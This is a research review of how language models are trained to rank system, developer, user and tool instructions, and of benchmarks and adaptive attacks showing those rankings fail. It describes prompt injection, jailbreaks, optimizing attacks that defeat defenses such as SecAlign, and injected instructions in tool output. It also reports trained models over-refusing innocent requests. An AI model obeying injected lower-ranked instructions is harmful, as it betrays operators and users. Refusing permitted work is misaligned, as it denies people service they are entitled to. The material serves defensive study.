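# How trained instruction hierarchies fail under simple conflicts and adaptive attacks

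## What an instruction hierarchy is and how models are trained to follow it

An instruction hierarchy ranks the instructions a language model receives by their source, so that the higher-ranked one takes precedence when two conflict. Usually the application operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any that the model reads in a web page, file or email. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their models to apply such a ranking because the models run inside products where several parties write into the same conversation, and some of them are hostile.

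In April 2024, researchers at OpenAI published the first method for training models to follow an instruction hierarchy and reported large gains in resistance to attack. Since then, other researchers have tested trained models in two ways. Some give a model two harmless instructions that contradict each other, such as to write at least 10 sentences and to write fewer than 5, and check which one it follows. Others attack the model and keep revising the attack until it works. Trained models often fail both kinds of test, and how much the developers' reported gains matter depends on how one interprets those failures.

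### Message roles and why operators need a ranking

A chat model takes its input as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the customer who builds an application on its models, and user messages from the person using that application. Assistant messages hold the model's own earlier replies, and tool messages hold what a program returned, such as search results or code output. The application, not the model, sets these roles.

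Ranking instructions by their source protects both the operator who deploys a model and the people who use it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced the idea, gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot. The dealer writes the bot's instructions once, and then any number of strangers can send it messages. If a stranger's message counts as much as the dealer's instructions, the stranger can talk the bot into selling a car for a dollar. Similarly, a user who asks an email assistant to read out the latest message does not want it to carry out an order that the sender hid inside. The paper compares a model without a ranking to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so that untrusted outsiders can reach private data and functions.

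The parties also cannot easily resolve their conflicts beforehand. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a paper on regulating systems that people steer with written instructions, describes a "prompt stack" in which the model provider, the application developer and the user each add a layer without fully seeing the others' constraints. A user may unknowingly ask for something that the operator has ruled out.

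OpenAI's current ranking has more levels than there are roles. The highest level is "root" rules, which OpenAI writes into the Model Spec and no message can override. Next are system, developer and user instructions, in that order, and then "guidelines", which are defaults that even a hint from the context can override. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one. Tool output, the model's own earlier replies and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants them some, as when a user asks the model to work through the steps in an attached file. Anthropic's approach for its Claude models starts from parties instead of message types. According to the news site The Decoder, Claude's constitution names Anthropic, the operators who build on its interface and the end users as the "principals" whose instructions the model should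 weigh.

In the 2024 paper, the system message came from the application developer. OpenAI later reserved the system role for itself and added a developer role between system and user. A "system prompt" in a research paper can therefore mean text from either the model provider or the application developer. In both cases, it outranks the user's messages.

All of this depends on the application putting each text under the right role. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that wraps around a model and assembles its input, treats correct labeling as a security requirement because the trained model gives more influence to any text under a privileged role, whoever wrote it. Wallace and colleagues had already noticed that developers of summarizing tools typically pasted their instruction and the outside text into one message, which leaves no role boundary between the two. They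 recommended putting the instruction in the system message and the outside text in the user message.

Attackers exploit the boundaries between roles in several ways. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in content that the model processes, meant to make the model depart from what its operator or user asked. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives through a third party's web page, document or email. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to obtain output that the model's developer has ruled out, such as help with a crime. Wallace and colleagues note that these attacks often contradict no earlier instruction in the conversation. Jailbreaks target the safety behavior that the developer trained into the model, so they fit awkwardly into an instruction hierarchy unless a system message also states the safety policy.

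### The ranking as a formula

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, gave the ranking an exact form. They order the roles system, developer, user, tool, and treat each role's instructions as a constraint, meaning the set of responses that would satisfy them. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the set that the $i$-th role allows, counting from the top. Then go down the roles and update a running set of permitted responses:

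$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The procedure keeps only the responses that also satisfy the next role's instructions. If none would remain, it skips that role and continues with the set unchanged.

Suppose a system message asks for at least 10 sentences, the user asks for fewer than 5, and there are no other messages. $B_0$ contains every response, and the system's constraint narrows it to $B_1$, the responses with at least 10 sentences. None of these has fewer than 5 sentences, so the intersection with the user's constraint is empty, and $B_2$ is the same as $B_1$. A 12-sentence answer is correct. A 4-sentence answer, a one-line refusal and a 7-sentence compromise, which satisfies neither request, all break the rule because they have fewer than 10 sentences. If the user had asked for fewer than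 15 sentences, the intersection would have contained all responses of 10 to 14 sentences, and the model would have had to produce one of those.

The formula is simpler than the behavior OpenAI wants, and the differences matter when designing a test. Suppose a user asks for fewer than 5 sentences, in Spanish, and only the length request conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. Read literally, the formula treats both requests as a single set, so it discards the Spanish request along with the length limit. Guo and colleagues evidently mean to drop only the conflicting part, and in the Model Spec OpenAI filters instructions one at a time.

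Tool output is a harder case because the formula gives it low authority rather than none. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to include a link to some site, and this doesn't conflict with anything the user wanted. Under the formula, the model should include the link. Under the Model Spec, it should ignore the instruction because tool output has no authority.

Intent also makes conflicts harder to identify. OpenAI counts an instruction as conflicting if it goes against the implied purpose of a higher-ranked one, even where the wording permits it. For example, no written constraint forbids the car dealer's chatbot from explaining the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, yet Wallace and colleagues class a request to do so as one that the model should not follow. Reasonable people could disagree about that, but hardly about a sentence count, which a short program can check.

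### The first published training method

The categories and style of evaluation that Wallace and colleagues used recur throughout later papers, though their experiment is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has long since replaced the model they used, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They divided lower-ranked instructions into two classes. An aligned instruction fits the goals and constraints of the higher-ranked text, like a customer's request that the car dealer's bot speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction opposes those goals or is unrelated to them. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones if it can, or refuse if there is no way to proceed.

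For aligned instructions, the team used what they called context synthesis. They had a model write a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts ("write a poem," "use Spanish," "use 20 lines"). They then spread the parts across different roles and trained the model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message. The training therefore rewarded the model for following legitimate instructions wherever they appeared.

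For misaligned instructions, the team used the opposite method, context ignorance, which trains the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For summarizing, translating and similar tasks, where the input is only material to work on, they assumed that no instruction in the input could be aligned. They generated the target answers by telling a model to treat everything in the text as data, discarded the cases in which the injected instruction still succeeded, and then trained without that warning. For web browsing, they trained a second model by trial and error to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the original model, which had not yet had this training. The target answer was the one the browsing model would have given to the search results without the planted instructions.

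The training data contained no jailbreaks, no attempts to extract passwords from the system message, and no injections through tools other than the browser. The team left these attacks out to test whether the training would generalize to them.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had gone through similar training without them. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main evaluations, and the largest gain was against attempts to extract the system message. Against kinds of attack left out of the training, it rose by up to 34%. General ability stayed about the same. A system message that explained the ranking in plain language did much worse than the training.

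Training led the model to over-refuse, meaning that it refused some requests the higher-ranked instructions permit. The trained model came close to the baseline on most tests of harmless instructions but did worse on two, one using innocent questions about the system message and the other using innocent requests written to resemble jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues said they had designed both tests to trigger over-refusal and did not expect users to notice much of it in ordinary use.

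The gain on jailbreaks, more than 30%, is the most impressive of the held-out results and also the hardest to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put the jailbreak texts in the system message, which has the highest privilege. A model that had only learned to rank messages by role would have had no reason to resist them there. The model probably learned something else as well, perhaps a tendency to refuse whatever resembles an attack. It also refused more innocent requests that looked like jailbreaks, which fits this explanation. The gain is still real, but these results weaken the paper's inference that the model had "learned to internalize the instruction hierarchy".

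Wallace and colleagues drew the attacks in their evaluation from public collections, handwritten examples and their own generators. Two of the public collections, Tensor Trust and Gandalf, grew out of online games in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password or a forbidden phrase. The researchers did not revise any attacks in response to the newly trained model. They acknowledged that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks" and planned to train explicitly against such attacks next.

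### Three training routes

Most later work teaches the same behavior in one of three ways. In supervised training, developers show the model a conversation containing conflicting instructions, along with a correct answer, and adjust the model to make that answer more probable. In training on preference pairs, they show it a correct and an incorrect answer to the same conversation and make the correct answer more probable relative to the incorrect one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

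Developers can combine these methods. Wallace and colleagues followed their supervised stage with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where scores derive from people's judgments. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies preference pairs to a five-level hierarchy and weights violations by severity. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning with small programs as graders. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) calls reinforcement learning a natural fit because developers can generate many conflicting instructions and reward the model for following the right one. It also warns that models find shortcuts, the classic example being to refuse everything.

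*When Context Gets Root* observes that modern training data consist largely of logged conversations with role labels, in which the assistant almost always does what the system prompt asks. A model trained on these logs learns to defer somewhat to the system role, even if no one wrote examples for that purpose.

StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses against prompt injection, also belong here, though they go by a different name. They train a model to keep instructions apart from data. Each training example has an instruction section and a data section. The researchers hide a second instruction in the data and teach the model to answer only the one in the instruction section. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes both as instruction-hierarchy defenses because they give the original instruction a higher privilege than the injected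 one. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) does the same because the model learns to rank instructions by their position in the input.

StruQ and SecAlign can fairly be classed as instruction hierarchies because separating instructions from data creates two levels, and the model never follows instructions from the lower one. Wallace and colleagues handled web pages and summarizing tasks the same way, so evidence about StruQ and SecAlign bears directly on that part of their method. It bears less on the boundary between system and user, because a user's instructions usually deserve to be followed and the model has to work out whether a given one conflicts with something above it. Wallace and colleagues drew the same distinction when they compared their method with StruQ, which trains models to ignore every instruction in the data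 section.

### Three kinds of test

The mildest test of a trained hierarchy is a harmless conflict. The tester writes two reasonable instructions that cannot both be followed, puts one in the system message and the other in the user message, and checks which one the model followed. *Control Illusion* (2025) uses pairs such as "answer only in English" and "answer only in French". Nobody is trying to deceive the model, and scoring the result requires no expert judgment. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of conflicts in which the model follows the higher-ranked instruction.

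OpenAI notes that a model may fail because the instruction was too complicated for it, so a low rate doesn't necessarily show that the model ignores the ranking. A careful study therefore includes a non-conflict control, which uses the same system instruction without the contradiction to check that the model can follow that instruction.

A fixed attack set is a more demanding test. Researchers collect attacks in advance and run them unchanged against every model. The results are easy to reproduce and compare, and nearly all the headline numbers in developers' papers include some results from fixed sets. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Some papers, including the one by Wallace and colleagues, instead report the share of attacks that fail and call it robustness.

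Attack success rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies define success the same way. Yang and colleagues require the model's reply to begin with a particular word that the injected instruction asked for, while Chen and colleagues count a success if the answer to the injected instruction appears anywhere in the reply. The choice of attacks matters even more. In Chen and colleagues' phishing test, a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ followed 0.8% of the injected instructions when the attacker simply inserted them and 39.4% when the attacker combined several known tricks, so testing only simple insertions would have made the model look nearly immune.

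Reports of an attack's success rate also need to state the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula gives only a rough idea, but it shows how a model can look safe on a single attempt and still be unsafe against an attacker who keeps trying.

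Adaptive attacks are the hardest test. The attacker observes how a particular model or defense responds, then revises the attack. The attacker may be a person, another model, or an algorithm that repeatedly edits text to improve a score. Guo and colleagues tested their own defense with paid people and a trained attacker model, in addition to their fixed test sets.

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a model will pass another. In a harmless conflict, the contradiction is obvious and both instructions are labeled with their true rank. An attacker can hide the contradiction or make low-ranked text appear to come from a higher rank, and a model that handles open contradictions well may never have learned to detect either trick. Conversely, a model that has learned to refuse text that looks like an attack will do well on a fixed attack set, but that habit doesn't help it resolve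 a harmless conflict, such as one involving a polite user's request for fewer than 5 sentences.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks has a different source. A fixed set samples from the attacks that people knew about when they compiled it, and the developer may have trained the model on similar ones. The score is an average over that sample, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for one input that works. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two reasons why such inputs are likely to exist: no training process can cover every situation, and a model can give the right outputs during training for unintended reasons, which then cause it to behave wrongly in a new situation. Yang and colleagues measured the gap. They took defenses with reported attack success rates near zero, gave an optimizing algorithm more information about the training than a real attacker would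 have, and raised the rate to as high as 96% on SecAlign.

To answer the objection that this privileged information makes the test unfair, Yang and colleagues show that attackers without it could exploit the same weaknesses. They also argue that because these defenses have no formal guarantees, a low attack success rate holds only for the attackers who tried and the effort they spent.

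## Tests in which system and user give contradictory formatting rules

*Control Illusion*, by Yilin Geng of the University of Melbourne and seven colleagues, found that six well-known models struggled with harmless conflicts that a model with a working instruction hierarchy should handle easily. The team released the study in February 2025, and AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, published the final version in March 2026.

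### How the test works

Geng and colleagues started with 100 everyday writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. To each task they added two formatting rules that contradict each other, taken from six pairs:

- write entirely in English, or entirely in French
- use only capital letters, or only lowercase
- write at least 300 words, or fewer than 50
- write at least 10 sentences, or fewer than 5
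- include the words "awesome" and "need", or leave them out
- use the word "like" at least five times, or fewer than twice

The researchers chose these rules because a program can check them and because models usually follow each one when it is given alone. They ran every task with every pair of rules twice, swapping which rule had priority, for a total of 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 prompts. Without the swap, a model that always writes in lowercase would appear to follow the system message perfectly whenever that message asked for lowercase.

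A second, enriched set of prompts contains the same conflicts in longer text. The average task grows from 15 words to 120 and the average rule from 10 to 89, which is closer to what an application developer might write. One of the researchers checked that the longer prompts kept the original meaning.

The team divided the text between the system and user messages in three ways. In the plain split, the system message contains only the rule that should take priority, which the paper calls the primary constraint, and the user message contains the task and the opposing rule. The second repeats the task in the system message, as many real applications do. The third adds a sentence to the system message telling the model to always follow the primary constraint.

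The tests also included two baselines. In the non-conflict control, the model got a single rule. The other baseline put both rules in the user message to find out which format the model prefers when neither rule outranks the other.

Each answer has one of three outcomes. The primary obedience rate, R1, is the share of answers that satisfy only the system's rule, and is this study's version of the compliance rate. R2 is the share that satisfy only the user's rule, and R3 is the share that satisfy neither. Partial compliance, such as an answer in both English and French, counts toward R3. Some answers open with a remark about the contradiction, which the team had a language model remove before checking the rest.

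### How often the system's rule survived

The models followed a formatting rule in 74.8 to 90.8% of answers when it was the only one given. When the user contradicted the system's rule, the models followed the system's rule in only 9.6 to 45.8% of answers, averaged over the conflict conditions for each model. Each table cell gives the percentage for the simple prompts, then the percentage for the enriched ones.

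| Model | One rule alone | Plain split | Task repeated | Rule emphasized | Average over conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 / 82.5 | 10.1 / 8.9 | 9.1 / 8.8 | 11.8 / 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 / 74.8 | 6.8 / 10.8 | 6.6 / 7.3 | 10.8 / 18.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 / 84.2 | 14.2 / 17.8 | 4.9 / 4.3 | 31.7 / 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 / 79.6 | 20.3 / 41.0 | 14.5 / 23.7 | 32.6 / 47.5 | 29.9 |
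| GPT-4o | 90.8 / 85.7 | 47.0 / 35.8 | 31.3 / 26.4 | 63.8 / 40.7 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 / 85.1 | 42.7 / 41.8 | 54.2 / 43.0 | 49.4 / 43.6 | 45.8 |

Inability to follow the rules can't explain a gap this large. Emphasizing the rule helped most models, but the best result in the table is still GPT-4o's 63.8%. Longer prompts helped some models and hurt others. In the plain split, Claude's rate doubled, while GPT-4o's fell by 11 points.

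Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.1 70B averaged only 6 points more than the 8B version, despite having almost nine times as many parameters. GPT-4o averaged 5 points less than GPT-4o mini, mostly because it did badly when the system message repeated the task. On simple prompts in the plain split, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini.

The percentages are weak evidence of how today's models would score, because all six models date from the second half of 2024 and their developers have since replaced them. Geng and colleagues attribute explicit instruction-hierarchy training only to the two GPT models, so a low score for Qwen or Llama may simply mean that its developers didn't teach it the ranking very thoroughly. The GPT models are the better test of whether such training works. They scored higher than the others, which suggests that the training has some effect, but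 they still broke the system's rule in more than half of the conflicts.

### Following the user, or following neither

A low R1 has two possible causes: the model may follow the user's rule instead, or it may satisfy neither. To separate these, Geng and colleagues define a priority adherence ratio, which leaves out the answers that satisfy neither rule:

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R1}{R1 + R2}$$

On simple prompts in the plain split, Qwen followed the system's rule in 10.1% of answers. The paper also reports that, among answers that followed one of the two rules, 14.4% followed the system's. If both numbers describe the same prompts, about 70% of answers followed one of the rules (10.1 / 0.144), so Qwen followed the user's rule in about 60% and neither rule in about 30%. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini, with a ratio of 47.5%, gives 43% for the system's rule, 47% for the user's and 10% for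 neither.

A model that ignored roles would have a ratio of about 50%, because each rule has priority in half of the prompts. Even a model with a fixed preference, such as always writing in lowercase, would satisfy the system's rule in half of the prompts and the user's rule in the other half. GPT-4o mini's 47.5% is roughly what a model that ignored roles would average. Qwen's 14.4% and Claude's 23.6% are much too low for that, so something in the setup pushed these two models toward the user's rule.

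Models may have favored the user's rule because of its position rather than its role. When the rules are split between the system and user messages, the system's rule always comes first and the user's rule always comes last, next to the task. A model that favors recent text, or text close to the task, would get the same low score as one that ranks users above system messages. A later study of 41 constraints adds controls that put both rules in the same message. The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the training, though it might matter little to an operator, since system messages come first in real applications too.

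The study measures preferences for particular formats separately, using the baseline that has both rules in the user message. If $R_{c1}$ and $R_{c2}$ are the rates at which the model obeys the two rules of a pair, its constraint bias is

$$\text{CB} = \frac{R_{c1} - R_{c2}}{R_{c1} + R_{c2}}$$

A bias of zero means no preference, and 1 or −1 means that the model always picks the same rule. A model that wrote in lowercase three times as often as in capitals would have a bias of 0.5 toward lowercase. Many of the measured biases were stronger. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and omitting keywords to including them. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models learned such preferences from their training text, most of which is in lowercase. Other preferences differed between models. Qwen strongly favored answers under 50 words, while Llama 8B favored answers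 over 300.

Bias explains some of the failures but not all of them. Claude had little preference either way on word length and still failed to follow the system's rule. The paper's example of a failure due to bias is less convincing, because Qwen always followed the user's rule in the language conflict, whichever language that rule required. That is a preference for the user's message or its position rather than for a language.

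The GPT models respected the ranking best on language and capitalization, and models in general did worse on rules that require counting while writing. The ranking itself may fail to carry over to harder rules, as the paper argues. The difficulty of counting could also explain the result, but the baseline limits this explanation because the team selected rules that models mostly obey in isolation.

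### When the model points out the contradiction

Models rarely mentioned that their instructions conflicted. In the plain split, Llama 70B did so in 20.3% of answers, Llama 8B in 15.9% and GPT-4o in 12.0%. The rate was below 3% for the other three models.

Noticing the conflict did not mean resolving it correctly. When Llama 8B mentioned the conflict, it went on to follow the user's rule in 50.3% of cases and the system's in 20.4%. GPT-4o behaved quite differently. In the answers where it acknowledged the conflict, R1 was 47.9%, R2 was 0.7% and R3 was 51.4%. Its priority adherence ratio is therefore

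$$\frac{47.9}{47.9 + 0.7} \approx 0.99$$

which looks almost perfect, although more than half of these answers satisfied neither rule. The ratio throws those answers away, so it needs to be read together with R3. Some of them may have been fairly sensible. The team counts a request for clarification as an acknowledgement, and a model that only asks which rule to follow will often satisfy neither. By the letter of the hierarchy, it should not have needed to ask.

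Geng and colleagues conclude from the GPT results that hierarchy training makes models handle conflicts more systematically. That is plausible, but it rests on few answers. If the 12.0% refers to the 1,200 simple prompts, GPT-4o acknowledged the conflict in 144 answers, of which 69 followed the system's rule, 74 followed neither rule and one followed the user's. GPT-4o mini never followed the user's rule after acknowledging a conflict, but it acknowledged one in only about 26 answers. GPT-4o followed the system's rule barely more often when it acknowledged the conflict than it did across all answers (47.0%).

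### Telling the model which rule wins

Models did far better when the prompt specified which rule took priority. The researchers labeled the rules as constraints 1 and 2 and told the model to follow the first over the second, putting both the rules and this instruction in the user message. Obedience to the favored rule then ranged from 52.4% for Llama 8B to 80.7% for GPT-4o mini, compared with 6.8% and 42.7% when the rules were simply split between the system and user messages.

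Most of the improvement came from the labels. When the researchers removed them and told the model to follow whichever constraint came first, no model reached 50%, and GPT-4o did no better than in the plain split. Moving the guidance from the user message to the system message didn't help either. With labels, all six models obeyed it less often there, some slightly and others considerably.

So these models could put one rule above another when the prompt stated which took priority, but they did not reliably do so based on a message's role. The labels are of little practical use to an operator, who can't number a rule that the user hasn't written yet.

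The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B further. They had GPT-4o write answers that obeyed a single rule, then added a contradictory rule to the prompt and kept the answer as the correct one. They trained on about 3,000 of these examples, plus 20,000 ordinary ones to preserve the model's general abilities. They made three versions, training each on four of the six kinds of conflict and testing it on the other two. This is a good design because a model that had only memorized how to resolve conflicts over sentence counts would fail on conflicts over language. However, the AAAI paper doesn't discuss this trial and bases its conclusions on the models as their developers released them.

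### Social authority compared with message roles

Models that give little weight to system and user roles may give more to other signs of rank. Text on the internet contains many examples of people deferring to bosses, experts and majorities, whereas developers introduce the "system" and "user" labels late in training. Geng and colleagues therefore put both rules in one user message and attributed each to a different source. In one version, a CEO requires one format and an intern the other. Another sets a peer-reviewed article in *Nature* against a personal blog, and a third sets a majority, such as 90% of surveyed experts, against a minority. The researchers varied the order of the rules and which rule had the more prestigious source.

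The priority adherence ratios, in percent, were higher in every case than for system and user roles.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

The paper concludes from this that social hierarchies influence models more strongly than roles do. That seems right for GPT-4o mini. The design is balanced, so a model that ignored the framing would score 50%. GPT-4o mini scored well above that on all three framings, while its score for roles showed little preference either way.

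The claim needs qualifying for the other two models. Qwen's 54.0% for the CEO is barely distinguishable from no effect. Claude followed the intern's rule over the CEO's and the blog's over *Nature*'s, which one would not expect from a model that had learned social deference. If influence means distance from 50% in either direction, the system/user arrangement influenced Qwen more than any social framing did, but in the wrong direction. Only the consensus framing moved all three models in the intended direction, and even there Claude's result depended heavily on the order of the rules, with Claude following the majority's rule in 75.6% of answers in one order and 30.8% in the other.

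Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later extended the comparison to the Llama models in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. Llama 3.1 70B obeyed the rule with the more prestigious source in 42.5 to 54.8% of simple prompts and 56.2 to 60.8% of enriched ones. In the plain split, it obeyed the system's rule at rates of only 14.2% and 17.8%. Llama 8B showed a similar gap. These are shares of all answers, including those that satisfied neither rule, so a rate above 50% means that the model clearly favored the prestigious source. Zeng and colleagues also raised obedience to the system's rule to as much as 92% by editing values inside the models as they ran, so the models could evidently follow it in a conflict.

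It is less clear whether models respond to how much authority a source has or only to the mention of a source. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, varied the authority behind a stated norm and found no consistent effect. Average conformity across eight models stayed between 80 and 88%, and a norm that a few people had casually mentioned produced about as much conformity as an order from top executives. The agents did not have to choose between two conflicting formatting rules, so this result doesn't directly contradict the *Nature* and CEO results.

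*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues the opposite for medical questions where a model may defer to someone else's opinion. According to the paper, deference rises with authority when the authority is socially recognized and fits the subject, like a board-certified physician's opinion on a diagnosis. It attributes an earlier null result to vague descriptions of competence and to users vouching for themselves, which models may discount. If this is right, a *Nature* article is a poorly matched authority on whether to write in lowercase, and a better-matched source might have influenced Claude and Qwen more.

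### Whether a user may overrule a formatting rule

Many of these failures arguably aren't failures, because an operator's preferred length is often just a house style, and a user who wants a shorter answer should be able to get one. OpenAI's published policy favors users in similar cases. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes most of the Model Spec as guidelines that users and developers can override. Under the April 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice has implicitly accepted some swearing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the model should generally provide a roast when a user asks for one, despite a default policy against abuse.

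But these are defaults that OpenAI wrote for cases where nobody has said otherwise, and a developer's explicit instruction outranks them. Under the April 2025 edition, models should honor user requests "unless they conflict with developer- or platform-level instructions", so the developer's instruction takes priority in a conflict over the number of sentences. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI similarly promises that customization and personalization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will never override a principle above the guideline level. The GPT models in the study predate both editions, but the 2024 Model Spec, which Geng and colleagues quote, also gives the developer's message precedence over a conflicting user message.

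The objection still has some force because OpenAI wants models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. In the plain split's simple prompts, the system message is a single sentence about format, with no hint of why the developer wanted it. A reasonable person could read "Answer with at least 300 words" as a starting point and let the user change it. The language rule is harder to read that way because it forbids any other language.

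The condition with the emphasized rule is the most useful check on this, because its system message states that the model must always follow the constraint, which can't fairly be read as an optional default. The emphasis raised the average across the six models from 23.5% to 33.4% on the simple prompts and from 26.0% to 30.7% on the enriched prompts, though Qwen hardly changed. Even if the whole improvement came from removing the ambiguity, most of the failures remained. GPT-4o, which had the highest score with the emphasized rule, followed it in 63.8% of simple prompts, compared with 90.8% when no user contradicted it.

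## Broader conflict benchmarks and the scores of 2026 models

*Control Illusion* tests six models from 2024 on formatting rules, which are only part of what operators write in system messages. Other benchmarks cover more kinds of instruction, add conflicts between users and tool output, and include models from 2026. On the most detailed of them, the two best models score above 97% and the worst scores 33%.

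### Aligned, conflicting and reference tests

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples. Its nine tasks fall into four groups: following formatting rules, doing language tasks such as translation, guarding a password, and using tools. The lower-ranked instruction may come from the user, an earlier turn of the conversation, or a tool's output. Programs score every answer.

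The researchers ran each task in three settings. In the reference setting, a single user message contains all the instructions, so the score measures how well the model does the task when roles don't matter. In the aligned setting, the instructions come from different roles but agree. In the conflict setting, a lower-ranked instruction contradicts the main one. For example, the system message may tell the model to extract the verbs from the user's text while the user asks for a Spanish translation. The table gives average scores for six of the models.

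| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Spreading the instructions across roles lowered most of these models' scores only slightly, but adding a contradiction lowered every model's score by at least 20 more points. Llama was an exception, and its results show why the test needs an aligned setting, where the instructions are spread across roles but don't conflict. Its score on one of the tool tasks fell from 89.0 to 20.3 in that setting, so its score of 2.2 under conflict is weak evidence about how it ranks users and tools.

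In most of their errors (61 to 93%, depending on the group of tasks), models followed only the lower-ranked instruction. They followed neither instruction in at most 3% of errors.

Earlier turns of a conversation also made the models follow the system message less reliably. On the formatting task, the six models averaged 85.9 when the rule and the question were in the same message and 83.5 when the rule moved to the system message. Adding a harmless earlier exchange lowered the average to 79.6. Conflicts in that exchange, in the model's previous reply or the user's previous request, lowered it to 68.9 and then to 59.5. When the user's current message also contradicted the rule, the average was 17.7.

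The models seem to have followed whichever instruction came last. When the researchers put the formatting rule in the latest user message and the contradiction in an earlier turn, the average score was 84.2, almost the same as with no conflict. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary training teaches models to do this, because users change their minds during a conversation. The same tendency may account for some of the failures in *Control Illusion*.

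The wording of the instructions affected scores more than it should have. On text-generation tasks, a stricter version of the higher-ranked instruction raised the average score from 28.3 to 50.6, and a stricter version of the lower-ranked one lowered it to 10.4. Explaining the ranking at the top of the system message had almost no effect. Llama 3.1 70B's average rose from 14.0 to 17.1, while GPT-4o did slightly worse in three of the four groups.

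### System prompts with many rules

Models also break system rules even when no other instruction conflicts with them. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, collected system prompts that people had written for custom chatbots and found an average of 5.1 checkable rules in each. They then tested several models on an adventure game whose system prompt contained 1 to 20 such rules. Pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew, although none of the instructions conflicted.

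The same team built System-IFEval by moving the constraints in a standard instruction-following test into the system message and leaving the task in the user message. These tests contain no conflict either. Some models that followed constraints well in a user message followed them less well in a system message.

Their conflict test, RealGuardrails, uses 14 system prompts adapted from real ones. In its 239 handwritten cases, the user either cooperates with the prompt or asks for something it rules out. For instance, one chatbot may write only sales emails, but a user asks it to email Apple's chief executive for help canceling a subscription. Another 504 cases fill the conversation with worked examples of an unrelated task to test whether the model drifts from its instructions. These tests resemble real applications more than a choice between English and French does, but a program can't easily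 score them. The team used GPT-4o as a judge, and it agreed with their own labels on 94% of 134 sampled answers.

### How IH-Benchmark builds and scores its tests

The most detailed scores for 2026 models come from *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026). Its 2,688 scenarios consist of 499 conflicts between system and user, 1,824 between user and tool output, and 365 controls with no conflict.

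The researchers sorted the higher-ranked requirements into seven categories: response format, permitted topics, accurate reporting, confidentiality, completing the user's task, which tools the model may use, and what it may use them on. The categories contain 48 families of similar tests, such as tests of bans on a particular word. For each family, a program fills in a template, varying how strictly the system message is worded and how the user phrases the request. In the tool conflicts, it also varies how the injected instruction appears in the tool's output.

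Some of the tool conflicts start from a prepared conversation in which the tool has already returned its text, so every model sees the same text. Others use simulated agents for coding, retail and health support. In these, the model chooses which tools to call and the simulator tracks the consequences, so a support ticket closed in one step stays closed in the next. The injected instruction is in the output of a tool the model needs for its task. Models called that tool in 98.3% of these runs, so few runs can have passed because the model never saw the instruction.

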